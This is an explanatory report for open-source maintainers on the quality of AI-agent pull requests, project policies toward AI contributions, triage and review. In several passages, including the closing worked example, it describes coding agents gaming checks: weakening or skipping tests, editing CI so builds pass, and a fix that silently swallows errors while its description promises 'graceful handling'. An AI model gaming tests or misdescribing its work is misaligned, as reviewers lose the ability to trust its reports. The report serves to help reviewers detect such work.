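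The table shows Kraishan's results by agent. Churn in this study is the number of later commits to the file the pull request changed most, relative to the size of the whole pull request. The odds ratios compare each agent's reverts with the human rate.

| Author | Median lines changed | Churn compared with people | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| :--- | ---: | :--- | ---: | :--- |
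| Codex | 63 | About the same | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 61 | About the same | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| Copilot | 76 | Somewhat lower | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 96 | Very slightly lower | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 495 | Clearly lower | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| People | 52 | | 11.5% | |

Claude Code's low churn is less impressive than it looks, because the larger size of its changes could explain nearly all of the difference from people. Churn here is the number of later commits per 100 changed lines. A typical human change has 52 lines and a typical Claude Code change has 495, so three later commits would give them scores of about 5.8 and 0.6. Kraishan reports medians of 5.3 and 0.5. In the plain count of later commits, Claude Code was only negligibly below people.

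The revert figures also need careful interpretation. Kraishan looked for commits that touched the same file and had messages that read like a revert. This method could apparently count a revert of some other change to that file, and it would miss a rewrite whose message didn't read like a revert. The human pull requests all came from projects that also had agent contributions, but most of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. Codex's low rate may partly reflect the projects and tasks that people use it for.

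No agent was best on every measure of maintainability. Codex left fewer to-do notes and over-long lines than people did. Claude Code's code was more deeply nested, with a median of four levels compared with three for people and the other agents. Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor usually added comments, while the median change by Codex, Devin or a person had none. Kraishan concludes that treating "AI-generated code" as a single category is a mistake. The differences between the products support that, but they don't show which agent would do best on the same task.

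### Bug fixes after the merge

Most faulty changes are repaired rather than reverted. To count repairs, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that edited the same files within 30 days. Human annotators and a language model then judged whether each one fixed the earlier change. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% had such a fix.

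Among pull requests from the same period, 3.7% of those by agents and 2.3% of those by humans needed a fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes in the 30 days came within the first week.

This result seems to conflict with the revert figures. Codex had the lowest revert rate of the five agents but the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%. Devin had the most reverts and a fix rate of 3.7%. The two studies cover almost the same months, so a ranking of agents by quality depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

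The agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues take this as a sign that agents largely finish their own jobs. Some of these fixes might be the next part of an unfinished task. In a small sample of Devin's changes to its own code, another research team found that 7 of 20 continued the original feature or fix. If agents split their work into more pull requests than people do, that could raise their fix rate without any extra bugs.

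The number of commits in a pull request was the clearest warning sign. Within a project, pull requests with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. This pattern fits the step-by-step calculation above, but harder tasks also take more commits, whether a person or an agent does them.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people, and traced later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the bugs. Agents introduced bugs slightly less often in every period, but the difference was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The tracing method is also unreliable: in an earlier evaluation by other researchers, only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had introduced one. Errors on that scale could easily hide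 a moderate difference in either direction.

The newest full year of data is less favorable to agents. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked every line added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as human lines. But agents' lines needed corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines, a difference of about 13 lines per thousand.

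Xia and Miller also found 14% more security warnings per line in agents' code, and 51% more severe warnings per line. Kraishan's result pointed the other way, but Xia and Miller used a fuller code scanner, counted warnings per line and chose projects that used agents regularly. Their result probably deserves more weight for a project that relies on agents now.

One of their findings bears indirectly on unattended work. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' code needed more later changes relative to human code. This relative burden was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. But the six project characteristics they tested, including this one, explained only 6% of the variation between projects, so review accounts for at most a small part of it. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

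### How long agents' code survives

Studies disagree about churn in the usual sense, the share of new code that someone soon rewrites or deletes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite work by Popescu and colleagues, who found that projects kept agents' code less often than human code. *Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that code from Copilot and Codex lasted longer than human code, with no clear difference for Devin. Code from Claude Code seemed not to last as long as human code, but that estimate rested on 31 pull requests, one of which supplied a third of the lines.

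Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested whether such disagreements come from the code or from the method of analysis. They analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. For example, they varied whether each line or each pull request counts once, and whether agents' code is compared only with human code in the same project.

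Code from a group of agents dominated by Copilot and Codex nearly always appeared to last longer than human code, though the difference was often not significant. For Devin, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across projects, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent, but in only 3 when the analyses allowed for lines in the same project changing together. A single pull request supplied 41.7% of all Devin's lines. No analysis found a difference within the same projects, but there was so little data that a difference smaller than threefold would not have shown up.

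Rahman and colleagues also repeated Popescu and colleagues' comparison on their own data. After three weeks, 77% of Cursor's lines of code and 82% of Claude Code's were unchanged, compared with 92% of people's and 96% of Copilot's. When agents and people were compared within the same projects, only Copilot's code still differed from people's, and it lasted longer. The raw percentages thus depend more on which projects people use each agent in than on the agents themselves.

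Even Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes was not clearly reproduced in Rahman and colleagues' data. There, agents' code needed fewer bug fixes than human code when fixes were identified by keywords in commit messages, and more when they were identified by a language model, but neither difference was statistically significant. Those data are older, which might explain some of the discrepancy, but the result is still a reason not to treat the 49% as settled.

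How long code survives unchanged is a doubtful measure of its quality. Developers change good code when they add features, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to edit it.

### Older models and unknown settings

Many of these studies are less independent than they look because they started from the same collection of agent pull requests, AIDev. These include the studies by Kraishan, Huang and colleagues, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues. Much of the AIDev material dates from December 2024 to July 2025, though some of the researchers added later data. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones those agents used.

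The mix of agents has also changed. Claude Code opened about 1% of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's data. In the newer Java data from Milanese and colleagues, where agents become common only from mid-2025, its share was 29%. The two datasets also cover different projects, so these figures don't measure market share, but the difference makes an average over the older data a poor guide to what a maintainer receives now.

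De Icaza writes that over the past year, AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong or lazy band-aids" to roughly the right approach, and estimates that about 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests now involve AI. This is one experienced maintainer's judgement about one library, and the contributors may have learned as much as the models improved. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues similarly found that agents' pull requests introduced fewer bugs in the second half of each project's period of agent use.

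Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and still show extra bug fixes. This could happen even as models improve, because a patch can take the right approach and still miss a case, and people may give better models harder tasks. No study here covers the models released since the summer of 2026, so claims about their code in real projects rest mainly on accounts like de Icaza's.

Even with fresh data, researchers would have trouble telling whether an agent ran unattended. They recognise an agent's work by traces such as the branch name, the account that opened the pull request or a co-author line in the commit message, none of which records the permission setting. The label "written by an agent" therefore covers both operators who checked every edit and operators who left the agent unattended.

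Rahman and colleagues' comparison of "human-supervised" agents with the "fully-autonomous" Devin can't show the effect of supervision, because they assign the labels by product. They would count a Claude Code run in full bypass mode as supervised, and Devin's work as autonomous even if a user read every line. The two groups also work in largely different projects, since 75% of the projects contained only one of them.

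Human code is an imperfect baseline too, because some people use agents without leaving a trace and their code is counted as human. This would usually make the difference between human and agent code look smaller than it is.

These studies don't compare the same agents on the same tasks with and without a person watching, so they can't measure the effect of YOLO mode. They show that merged agent code isn't uniformly bad, which counts against the strongest criticisms of machine-written code. But merged code has already passed whatever checks the project had. The fixes in the SwiftTerm fork never became pull requests, so a study of merged work would miss them.

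### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

A change that passes its tests may still not be worth keeping. Besides mishandling spaces, the `parse()` fix could duplicate a helper that exists elsewhere, change an error message that other programs read, or solve the problem in code that the maintainer plans to remove. A test can catch the changed message if somebody thinks to write one, but the maintainer may never have written down the plan to remove that code.

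De Icaza finds that many agents still take the shortest path to a passing test without considering the library as a whole. Before reading incoming patches closely, de Icaza runs AI reviewers on them, and these reviewers routinely find design flaws, rare side effects and subtle changes that would break other people's programs. They also find problems in de Icaza's own code, so the failing isn't unique to agents. But a person who has maintained a library for seven years is more likely to know which shortcuts will cause trouble later.

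Benchmarks have begun to grade changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The coding company Cognition released one such benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, in October 2026. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Someone therefore still needs to review the changes made by even one of the strongest models available.

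## Deciding which agent contributions a project accepts

An agentic pull request is one whose code an agent wrote wholly or mainly. These requests now take very little effort to produce, but a project that reviews what it merges has to spend a person's time on each one it considers. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) quote a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib as saying that AI "changes the cost balance between generating and reviewing code". They also describe a 19,000-line pull request to Node.js, which a member of the project's steering committee generated with Claude Code. In response, more than 80 developers backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

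Besides allowing or banning AI, maintainers can limit how many pull requests a person opens, decide whose to read first, or stop taking outside code altogether.

### What a review costs

Suppose a full review takes 90 minutes, including discussion with the contributor. If *p* is the chance that a review ends in a merge, the project spends on average 1.5/*p* reviewer hours per merged change.

- At a 10% chance, that is 15 hours.
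- At 50%, it is 3 hours.
- At 70%, it is about 2 hours.

Maintainers can save much more time by being selective about which requests they review in full than by reading twice as fast. Suppose a project receives 100 requests, of which 10 deserve merging, and each full review takes 1.5 hours. Reviewing them all takes 150 hours, or 15 hours per merged change. Reading twice as fast would cut that to 7.5 hours. If a maintainer instead spends five minutes on each request first, and rejects 80 of the 90 bad ones and, by mistake, one good one, the first pass takes about 8 hours and the 19 remaining reviews take 28.5. That comes to about 4 hours for each of the nine merged changes. However, the contributor whose good work was rejected may not come back.

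Projects used to need such a filter less. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites research on 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools existed, of which projects merged 84.7%. At that rate, each merged change takes less than 2 hours of review, and filtering saves very little time.

### How much slop projects receive

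"AI slop" commonly means generated contributions of low quality or value that take up reviewers' time. Because what counts as slop is a matter of judgement, Raskin and colleagues counted maintainers' own decisions. Some maintainers rename or label pull requests they consider slop, so the researchers searched 10,000 popular GitHub repositories for those names and labels. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories.

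The monthly count was 13 in September 2025 and 62 in January 2026. It peaked at 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that level through July, when the data end.

Maintainers closed about 98% of these slop-labeled pull requests without merging them, half of them within about six and a half hours. Maintainers have usually decided against a request by the time they label it as slop, so the figure mostly reflects how they use the label, not how often projects reject agents' code.

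The median flagged request changed only 37 lines in two files, and two-thirds of the flagged requests linked to an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the project's page. A small change or a linked issue is therefore weak evidence that somebody took care.

Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each request. The table shows the most common reasons maintainers gave, plus build failures. A request can have several reasons. The last column leaves out Hugging Face's Transformers library and Click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, which together supplied 42% of the sample.

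| Reason | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
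| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |
| Build failed | 42 | 40 |

Raskin and colleagues write that most requests had no stated reason, but by their own count about a quarter lacked one, and only one in ten did outside the two large projects. They suspect that tired maintainers stop explaining themselves, though some projects may have a policy of not replying.

The study surely undercounts slop, because a maintainer can close a bad request without labelling it slop. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, published in October 2026, gives a much higher figure, with slop making up an estimated 25% of incoming pull requests overall and 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors.

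Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the 25% figure is an average of what 111 respondents believed. The Linux Foundation recruited them through its own newsletters and through partners, including Red Hat, which sponsored the survey. Maintainers fed up with slop were probably more likely to answer, so the figure may be too high for open source as a whole.

Even if it's right, slop directly adds less review work than the complaints suggest. If a project fully reviewed all slop and merged none of it, a queue with 25% slop would take a third more review work per merged change than the same queue without it (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). At 31% slop, it would take 45% more. Closing slop quickly lowers both figures.

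The growing volume of contributions and the effect on maintainers' morale may matter more. In the same survey, 59% of maintainers reported more incoming contributions, and burnout was the top concern in large projects. Carter reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers of large projects say AI-assisted contributions have made reviews take longer.

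Slop may also decline as models improve. In 2025, worthless AI-written security reports overwhelmed curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by April 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said these had stopped and that really good reports, almost all made with AI, were arriving in growing numbers. Other projects may not see the same change, because security reports differ from code and curl had stopped paying for them in the meantime, but a rule that made sense in 2025 may already be out of date.

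### What other projects have decided

Most projects with a written policy allow AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended Hora and Robbes's earlier study to 281 policies. Of these, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it; 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code.

These percentages cover only projects that have a policy. Hora and colleagues found policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories, about one in eight, and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 45% of the 119 people who answered the question said their project had a formal policy; 35% said the policy permitted AI and 10% that it banned AI. The respondents were probably more interested in the subject than the average maintainer.

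A maintainer can use the 281 policies to see which rules contributors will recognise, but not which rules work. Hora and colleagues say it's unclear whether the countermeasures against slop keep out bad contributions without discouraging good ones.

Policies also change quickly. Projects had revised half of the 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy at least once, though they had created 84 of the 92 only in 2026. Most commit messages didn't explain the revision. Of the 31 that did, eight concerned stricter quality controls and three concerned restrictions on the use of AI.

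Some projects have moved in opposite directions. NetBox, a tool for documenting computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added guidance for agents, while Godot, a game engine, became stricter. In *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (June 2026), the Godot Foundation announced that it would allow AI only for menial help such as code completion and would require people to write all substantial code themselves. It also promised to revisit the rules as the tools change. Any project writing a policy now would do well to date it and make the same promise.

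### Banning AI-written code

A few projects ban AI completely. The Zig programming language project accepts no text or code from a language model, and the video downloader yt-dlp rejects AI tools for "any kind of contribution". NLnet Labs accepts only code and documentation written by people. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source projects, has changed its terms of service to ban LLM-generated contributions.

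One argument for banning AI-generated code is that a model can reproduce code from its training data, and the project may not have the right to publish that code. Yang and colleagues found that some projects reject AI-generated code for this reason. A ban also spares the maintainer from deciding how much AI help is too much.

The Godot Foundation argues that volunteers have much less reason to spend their free time reviewing code, even good code, if the contributor just passes their comments to a model. Reviewing is tedious and usually unpaid, and part of the reward is that a newcomer learns something and may become a maintainer.

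Bans are hard to enforce. Only 13.9% of the flagged requests in the slop study disclosed AI use at the start, and a ban gives contributors another reason to hide it. Maintainers then have to guess, and may wrongly accuse someone of lying. Click bans generative AI, yet its maintainers flagged 291 requests from 256 people, though some of those may have arrived before the ban. A written rule does at least let maintainers close such requests quickly.

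A ban on agent-written code will catch careless contributors more often than careful ones, who can read the code, tidy it up and remove signs that an agent wrote it. That may be enough for a project that mainly wants to avoid bad code, but not for one worried about licensing, because tidying the code doesn't change where it came from.

The drawbacks of a ban also grow as more people use AI. At SwiftTerm, where de Icaza estimates that most pull requests now involve AI, a ban would exclude most contributors or lead most of them to hide that they use it.

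Godot's partial ban avoids some of this by focusing on larger changes. Under the policy text that Hora and colleagues quote, changes of fewer than 15 lines are presumed trivial. The six-line `parse()` fix would qualify, but Godot also forbids autonomous agents and vibe coding, and automatically bans people who use them. An operator who let an agent make the fix without reading it would still break the rules.

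### Allowing AI on conditions

Most policies permit AI if a person meets certain conditions. The rust-analyzer project, which makes a code-analysis tool for the Rust language, requires "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI". PostHog, an analytics product, tells contributors to understand and test their code and be ready to explain it. Many policies also require contributors to disclose AI use or take responsibility for the result.

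Accepting agent contributions under set conditions keeps the people who use agents well, and the conditions concern things that affect quality. But a maintainer can't see whether a contributor understands a change, and 26% of projects in the Linux Foundation's survey had no way to verify AI-assisted contributions.

Asking the contributor questions used to be a decent check. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the query engine Apache DataFusion, complains in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that review comments get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that a person understood the question. Of the 281 policies, 27.8% try to prevent this by banning AI from conversations, but that rule is just as hard to enforce.

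Conditions work better when a maintainer can check them without trusting the contributor. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, asks for a screenshot or video that shows the change working, and its bot closes pull requests without proof of testing. An agent can produce a screenshot too, but it has to run the program to do so, and some contributors skip that step.

A project may not need a separate rule for AI contributions. Yang and colleagues describe a group of projects that apply their existing standards for quality and size to all contributors. That seems sensible for a small library with a few pull requests a month. A project with hundreds will probably want an AI rule it can cite when it closes a pull request without a full review.

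### Ruling out autonomous agents

Rules like uv's ban on autonomous agents appear in at least 26 of the 281 policies, including those of the code editor Zed and the command-line tool Starship. Without such a rule, the maintainer may be the first person to consider whether a change was worth sending.

The rule is as hard to enforce as a full ban, because the account usually belongs to a person either way. The Python library Requests therefore bans accounts that behave like bots, such as those that open pull requests in bulk, whether or not a person owns them.

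A few projects address agents directly. The contribution guide of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instructs fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. This instruction is easy to add, and an agent that reads it may well comply, but it won't stop an agent that never opens the guide or whose operator has told it to ignore such instructions.

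Vitest, a testing tool, uses a better method, in which maintainers label a suspicious pull request "maybe automated" and the project closes it after three days unless a real person responds. Maintainers don't have to prove that an agent wrote the request, and a contributor whose request was labeled by mistake only needs to reply. An agent could also write the reply, but only if someone has set it up to do so.

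### Limiting open pull requests

A limit on each contributor's open pull requests can be enforced without determining who or what wrote the code. GitHub (2026) introduced such a limit in June for people without write access to a repository. Anyone at the limit has to close a pull request, or wait for the project to merge one, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

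GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit. It also argues that contributors who can keep only a few requests open will choose their best ones. It quotes Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, who says the limit "makes it much easier to want to look" at what comes in. GitHub selected the endorsements in its own announcement, and it published no figures on how much slop the limits prevent.

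Since August, maintainers have also been able to set one limit for all of an organisation's repositories, as GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains. Projects can also set a limit by rule. Kilo Code, which makes a coding agent, asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time. DataFusion introduced limits after some people sent ten or more pull requests in one day.

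Limits work well against people like these, but most slop comes from others. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 people, and the median person sent one. Even a limit of one open request per person would have let each person's first request through, so it could have stopped at most 712, or about 40%, unless those people also had unflagged requests open. The real share would be lower, because the limit applies separately to each repository and a person can open a new request as soon as a maintainer closes the last one.

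GitHub says it is looking for ways to catch people who spread pull requests across many repositories. In the meantime, a limit on pull requests is still worth setting, since it takes a minute and barely affects a contributor who sends one careful change.

### Reading known contributors' work first

Lamb used to put new contributors first, because the projects needed people to write code and teaching them was an investment. Now agents produce more code than the maintainers can review, and longtime contributors sometimes wait weeks for Lamb's attention. In October 2026, Lamb announced a different order of priority:

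1. People who actually use the software.
2. People who have contributed before.
3. Requests that other contributors have already approved.
4. People with GitHub accounts more than a year old and a reasonable history in other projects.

Putting users first makes sense because they know which problem needs solving, can tell whether the agent solved it, and have a reason to keep working on the change until it's right. Lamb is spending the 90 minutes from the earlier calculation where a merge seems most likely.

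This is only the order in which a maintainer chooses to read requests, so it doesn't close any of them. In a long queue, a request at the bottom may never get a review, so ranking it last may differ little from closing it. A maintainer who uses this order should probably tell contributors, so that they don't wait for months without knowing why.

Some projects use reputation more strictly. The Ghostty terminal project keeps a public list of people who have submitted bad AI contributions, blocks them, and invites other projects to use the list. Raskin and colleagues also mention systems in which an existing contributor has to vouch for a new one. A public list can discourage repeat offenders, but a mistaken entry could get someone blocked from every project that uses it.

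Reputation is also weak evidence of security. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that the new restrictions help with volume but not with trust. The malicious releases in the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two well-known attacks on open-source software, came from trusted developer accounts. A contributor's good record can justify reviewing their change sooner, but it never justifies skipping the review.

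### Taking reports instead of code

A contributor's agent-written code isn't worth much if a maintainer can get the same change from an agent. Lamb makes this point about DataFusion, whose maintainers can use an agent themselves without the added effort of going through another person. But they can't easily find out on their own that something is broken and matters to a real user.

As a rough calculation, suppose the maintainers can produce and check a change with their own agent in 3 hours. An outside request takes 1.5/*p* hours per merged change, where *p* is its chance of merging, so it saves time only if *p* is above 50%. If the project's own process gets down to 2 hours, *p* must be above 75%. This calculation leaves out the value of training future maintainers, and of ideas the maintainers would never have had.

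The drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue refuse pull requests from outsiders, according to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026). Flue automatically closes each one and turns it into an issue if it reports or fixes a bug, or into a discussion if it proposes a feature. PocketBase, a database program, has temporarily restricted pull requests to existing collaborators because of AI spam. Others can still propose a fix by opening an issue that links to their own copy of the code.

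GitHub has made this easy to enforce. Since February 2026, maintainers have been able to restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off completely (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). Turning them off also hides existing pull requests, which makes past decisions harder to look up.

The cloud company Vercel offers the most detailed example of a project using its own agents to fix bugs. By late June 2026, its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce a bug, write a fix and review that fix before a person decides whether to merge it. Four weeks later, the company said, the system wrote 25 to 35% of merged pull requests and closed 70 to 80% of issues.

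Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, explains that the team comes to trust a particular agent setup after watching it fix a certain kind of bug many times. Maintainers have no such record for a stranger's pull request, because they don't know the model, instructions or permission setting behind it. The team's own setup would therefore have an advantage even if the stranger used exactly the same agent.

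Vercel's figures come from the company itself, and an issue can be closed without the problem being fixed. A company can also pay the running costs of this approach more easily than a volunteer can. The project still has to review everything its agents write, and outsiders can send bad reports instead of bad code. GitHub seems to expect this, since it has been developing limits on issues as well. A project that never accepts outside code will also find it harder to recruit its next maintainer.

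### The objection that filters punish newcomers

Many of these rules depend on who sent the code. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, argues that this puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Its main example is a bot in the Transformers repository that flags pull requests from new GitHub accounts and from people who have copied an unusually high number of repositories within 24 hours, and neither criterion depends on the code itself.

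The objection has some merit. In the Linux Foundation's survey, 71% of maintainers said AI makes it easier for newcomers to contribute, but filtering by account age can remove that benefit. Raskin and colleagues also accept that maintainers may have labelled some beginners' honest work as AI slop.

Only 4.1% of the people behind the flagged pull requests protested, which could mean that maintainers were usually right. But a beginner whose first contribution is labeled "slop" may leave without protesting, and no study of pull requests would measure the loss to the project.

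Lamb admits that newcomers need a record to get a review but can't build one without being reviewed. He argues, however, that giving everyone equal priority leaves the project short of attention, and that "motivated contributors will find a way". Godot requires people with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission for new features and major restructuring, but still lets them fix bugs and improve the documentation. According to Pipeline Mag, GitHub has since 28 October let maintainers exempt people from its limits based on account age or number of merged pull requests, and new accounts can still contribute up to the limit.

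Maintainers can't read everything, and a person's record helps predict whether a change is good. Evidence in the request itself can also help predict this. Suppose 10% of newcomers' requests deserve merging, and that 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Among the requests with such a test, about 31% deserve merging (0.08/0.26). If each review takes 1.5 hours, reviewing only those requests takes about 5 hours per merged change, compared with 15 for reviewing them all. A newcomer can provide such a test on the first day, without first having to hold an account for a year.

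### A short triage sequence

Most projects would probably do best to start by allowing AI on conditions that a maintainer can check, and setting a low limit on open pull requests from strangers. A full ban on AI suits a project that is mainly concerned about where its code comes from. Closing the project to outside code makes more sense for a team that already has an agent setup it trusts and can afford to run.

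Whichever rule a project chooses, it can sort incoming requests with a few simple checks before anyone starts a full review. The checks below are listed with the quickest first. If a request fails one, the maintainer can close it or send it back with a saved one-line reply that gives the reason. Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications, has a bot that also invites people to resubmit if it closed their request by mistake, which takes little effort and limits the harm to newcomers.

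1. Check the form. A bot can return a request that ignores the template or leaves out a required statement about AI use.
2. See whether the request changes the project's automated checks. Raskin and colleagues found some that edited or removed these checks to make the build pass. Without a good reason for the edit, a passing build means nothing.
3. Build the project and run the tests on a machine without credentials, since this can run the contributor's code.
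4. Search for another open request that does the same thing, and for signs that somebody has already fixed the problem.
5. Read the linked issue. A link alone isn't enough. A maintainer should have agreed that the problem needs fixing, and nobody else should be assigned to it.
6. Look for evidence that the change works, preferably a test that fails without it.
7. Decide whether one person could review the change in one sitting. If not, ask the contributor to split it.
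8. Ask one specific question and allow a week for the answer. For the `parse()` fix, it might be what now happens to input made up only of spaces.
9. Put the remaining requests in order, with those from people who use the software near the top, and give each a full review when its turn comes.

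## Reviewing a change that an agent wrote

A pull request that has passed triage may still be wrong. Agents' pull requests tend to look finished, with a long description, tidy formatting and passing tests. A reviewer who opens the diff first can easily check the code against its description instead of the problem. The steps below therefore start with the problem and leave the code until later.

1. Confirm that the problem exists and that the project wants it fixed. This catches duplicates, bugs that somebody has already fixed, and features nobody asked for.
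2. Reproduce the problem on the current version. This catches misread bug reports, and it gives the reviewer an input with a known correct result.
3. Check that the change stays within the problem. This catches unrelated edits, which take time to review and can hide a mistake.
4. Read the changes to the tests, then the code. This catches tests that the agent weakened to get a pass.
5. Search the repository for code that already does the job. This catches duplicate functions and often turns up a shorter fix.
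6. Inspect the dependencies and the build and release configuration. This catches packages nobody needs, and edits that could run code on a maintainer's machine or alter the next release.
7. Run the change on the input from step 2, then on one the contributor didn't choose. This catches wrong results that no test checks.
8. Ask the contributor to explain one design choice in their own words. This catches people who don't understand what they sent.

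### A fix that hides the bug

Suppose a small Python library adds up the amounts in bank statements. A user reports that it crashes on the amount "1,250.00", because Python can't convert text with a comma into a number. An operator gives the issue to an agent and submits the result as "Fix crash on amounts with thousands separators", with "graceful handling" promised in the description. All tests pass.

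```diff
# src/statement.py
 def total(amounts):
     result = 0
     for text in amounts:
-        result += float(text)
+        try:
+            result += float(text)
+        except Exception:
+            continue
     return result

# tests/test_statement.py
 def test_unreadable_amount():
-    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
-        total(["10.00", "ten"])
+    assert total(["10.00", "ten"]) >= 0
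+
+def test_thousands_separator():
+    assert total(["10.00", "1,250.00"]) > 0

# pyproject.toml
-dependencies = []
+dependencies = ["money-format"]
```

This pull request would do well in triage because it is short, links to a real issue, and includes a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

At step 1, the reviewer opens the issue and finds the user's statement, a maintainer's comment confirming the bug, and no competing pull request. This request passes, but many don't. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 rejected agentic pull requests by reason. Problems with the request itself, such as duplicating another one, accounted for 31%, and incorrect code for only 3%. A change can also be correct but fail to solve the problem. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that maintainers closed because it sped up something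 other than the bottleneck.

At step 2, the reviewer runs the old code on the user's statement, which lists 10.00, 1,250.00 and 40.00. Python stops with an error about the second amount. The reviewer adds the three amounts by hand and writes down the total, 1,300.00.

At step 3, the reviewer looks only at which files and functions the request changes. A fix for this bug should need only a change to `statement.py` and a new test. The edit to `pyproject.toml`, which lists the packages the library needs, is unexpected. So is the edit to `test_unreadable_amount`, since the issue concerns an amount that any person can read. Agentic pull requests often serve more than one purpose. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 39.9% of them did, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. Most of the common combinations, such as a feature plus its tests, were harmless.

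### Reading the tests before the code

Tests show in concrete values what the contributor thinks the code should do. It helps to read them first, because the code may look so plausible that the reviewer stops asking what the right answer would be.

Here the old test required an error when an amount was unreadable, but the new version accepts any total that isn't negative. The added test is also too weak. It should require a total of 1,260 for 10.00 and 1,250.00, but it accepts anything above zero. Even before reading the code, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that it gets the total wrong.

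*The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogues ways that agents cheat on programming tasks, lists similar signs. An agent may weaken an assertion (the line that states the expected result), mark a test as skipped or as expected to fail, or replace a saved copy of the correct output with whatever the new code produces. It may also write code that works only for the sample inputs in the tests. A reviewer can search a diff for most of these in a minute or two, and can also check whether a mock has replaced the part that needed testing.

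Agents don't seem to typically loosen tests in work that gets merged. *Testing with Coding Agents* found that agent-supported pull requests were less likely than human ones of the same size in the same project to modify existing tests (odds ratios 0.70 to 0.76) or delete them (0.51 to 0.77). When they did modify tests, they more often added assertions. The study covers only merged pull requests, so reviewers may have stopped the worst cases. It also cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests. They did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the right behaviour, since nothing prompts an agent to look at a passing test.

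More often the tests are missing or irrelevant to the change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the agentic pull requests that changed program code changed no tests. Among merged Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, only 22.5% had tests from the agent that ran more of the changed lines than the existing tests did. Most of the others added tests that ran different code.

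Error handling had the least testing. Tests missed 81% of the new Python lines inside blocks that catch errors. The Java figure was 86%, but it comes from only 43 lines. In the invented request, the two tests run every new line, so a coverage report would show 100%, but coverage doesn't measure whether the tests check the result.

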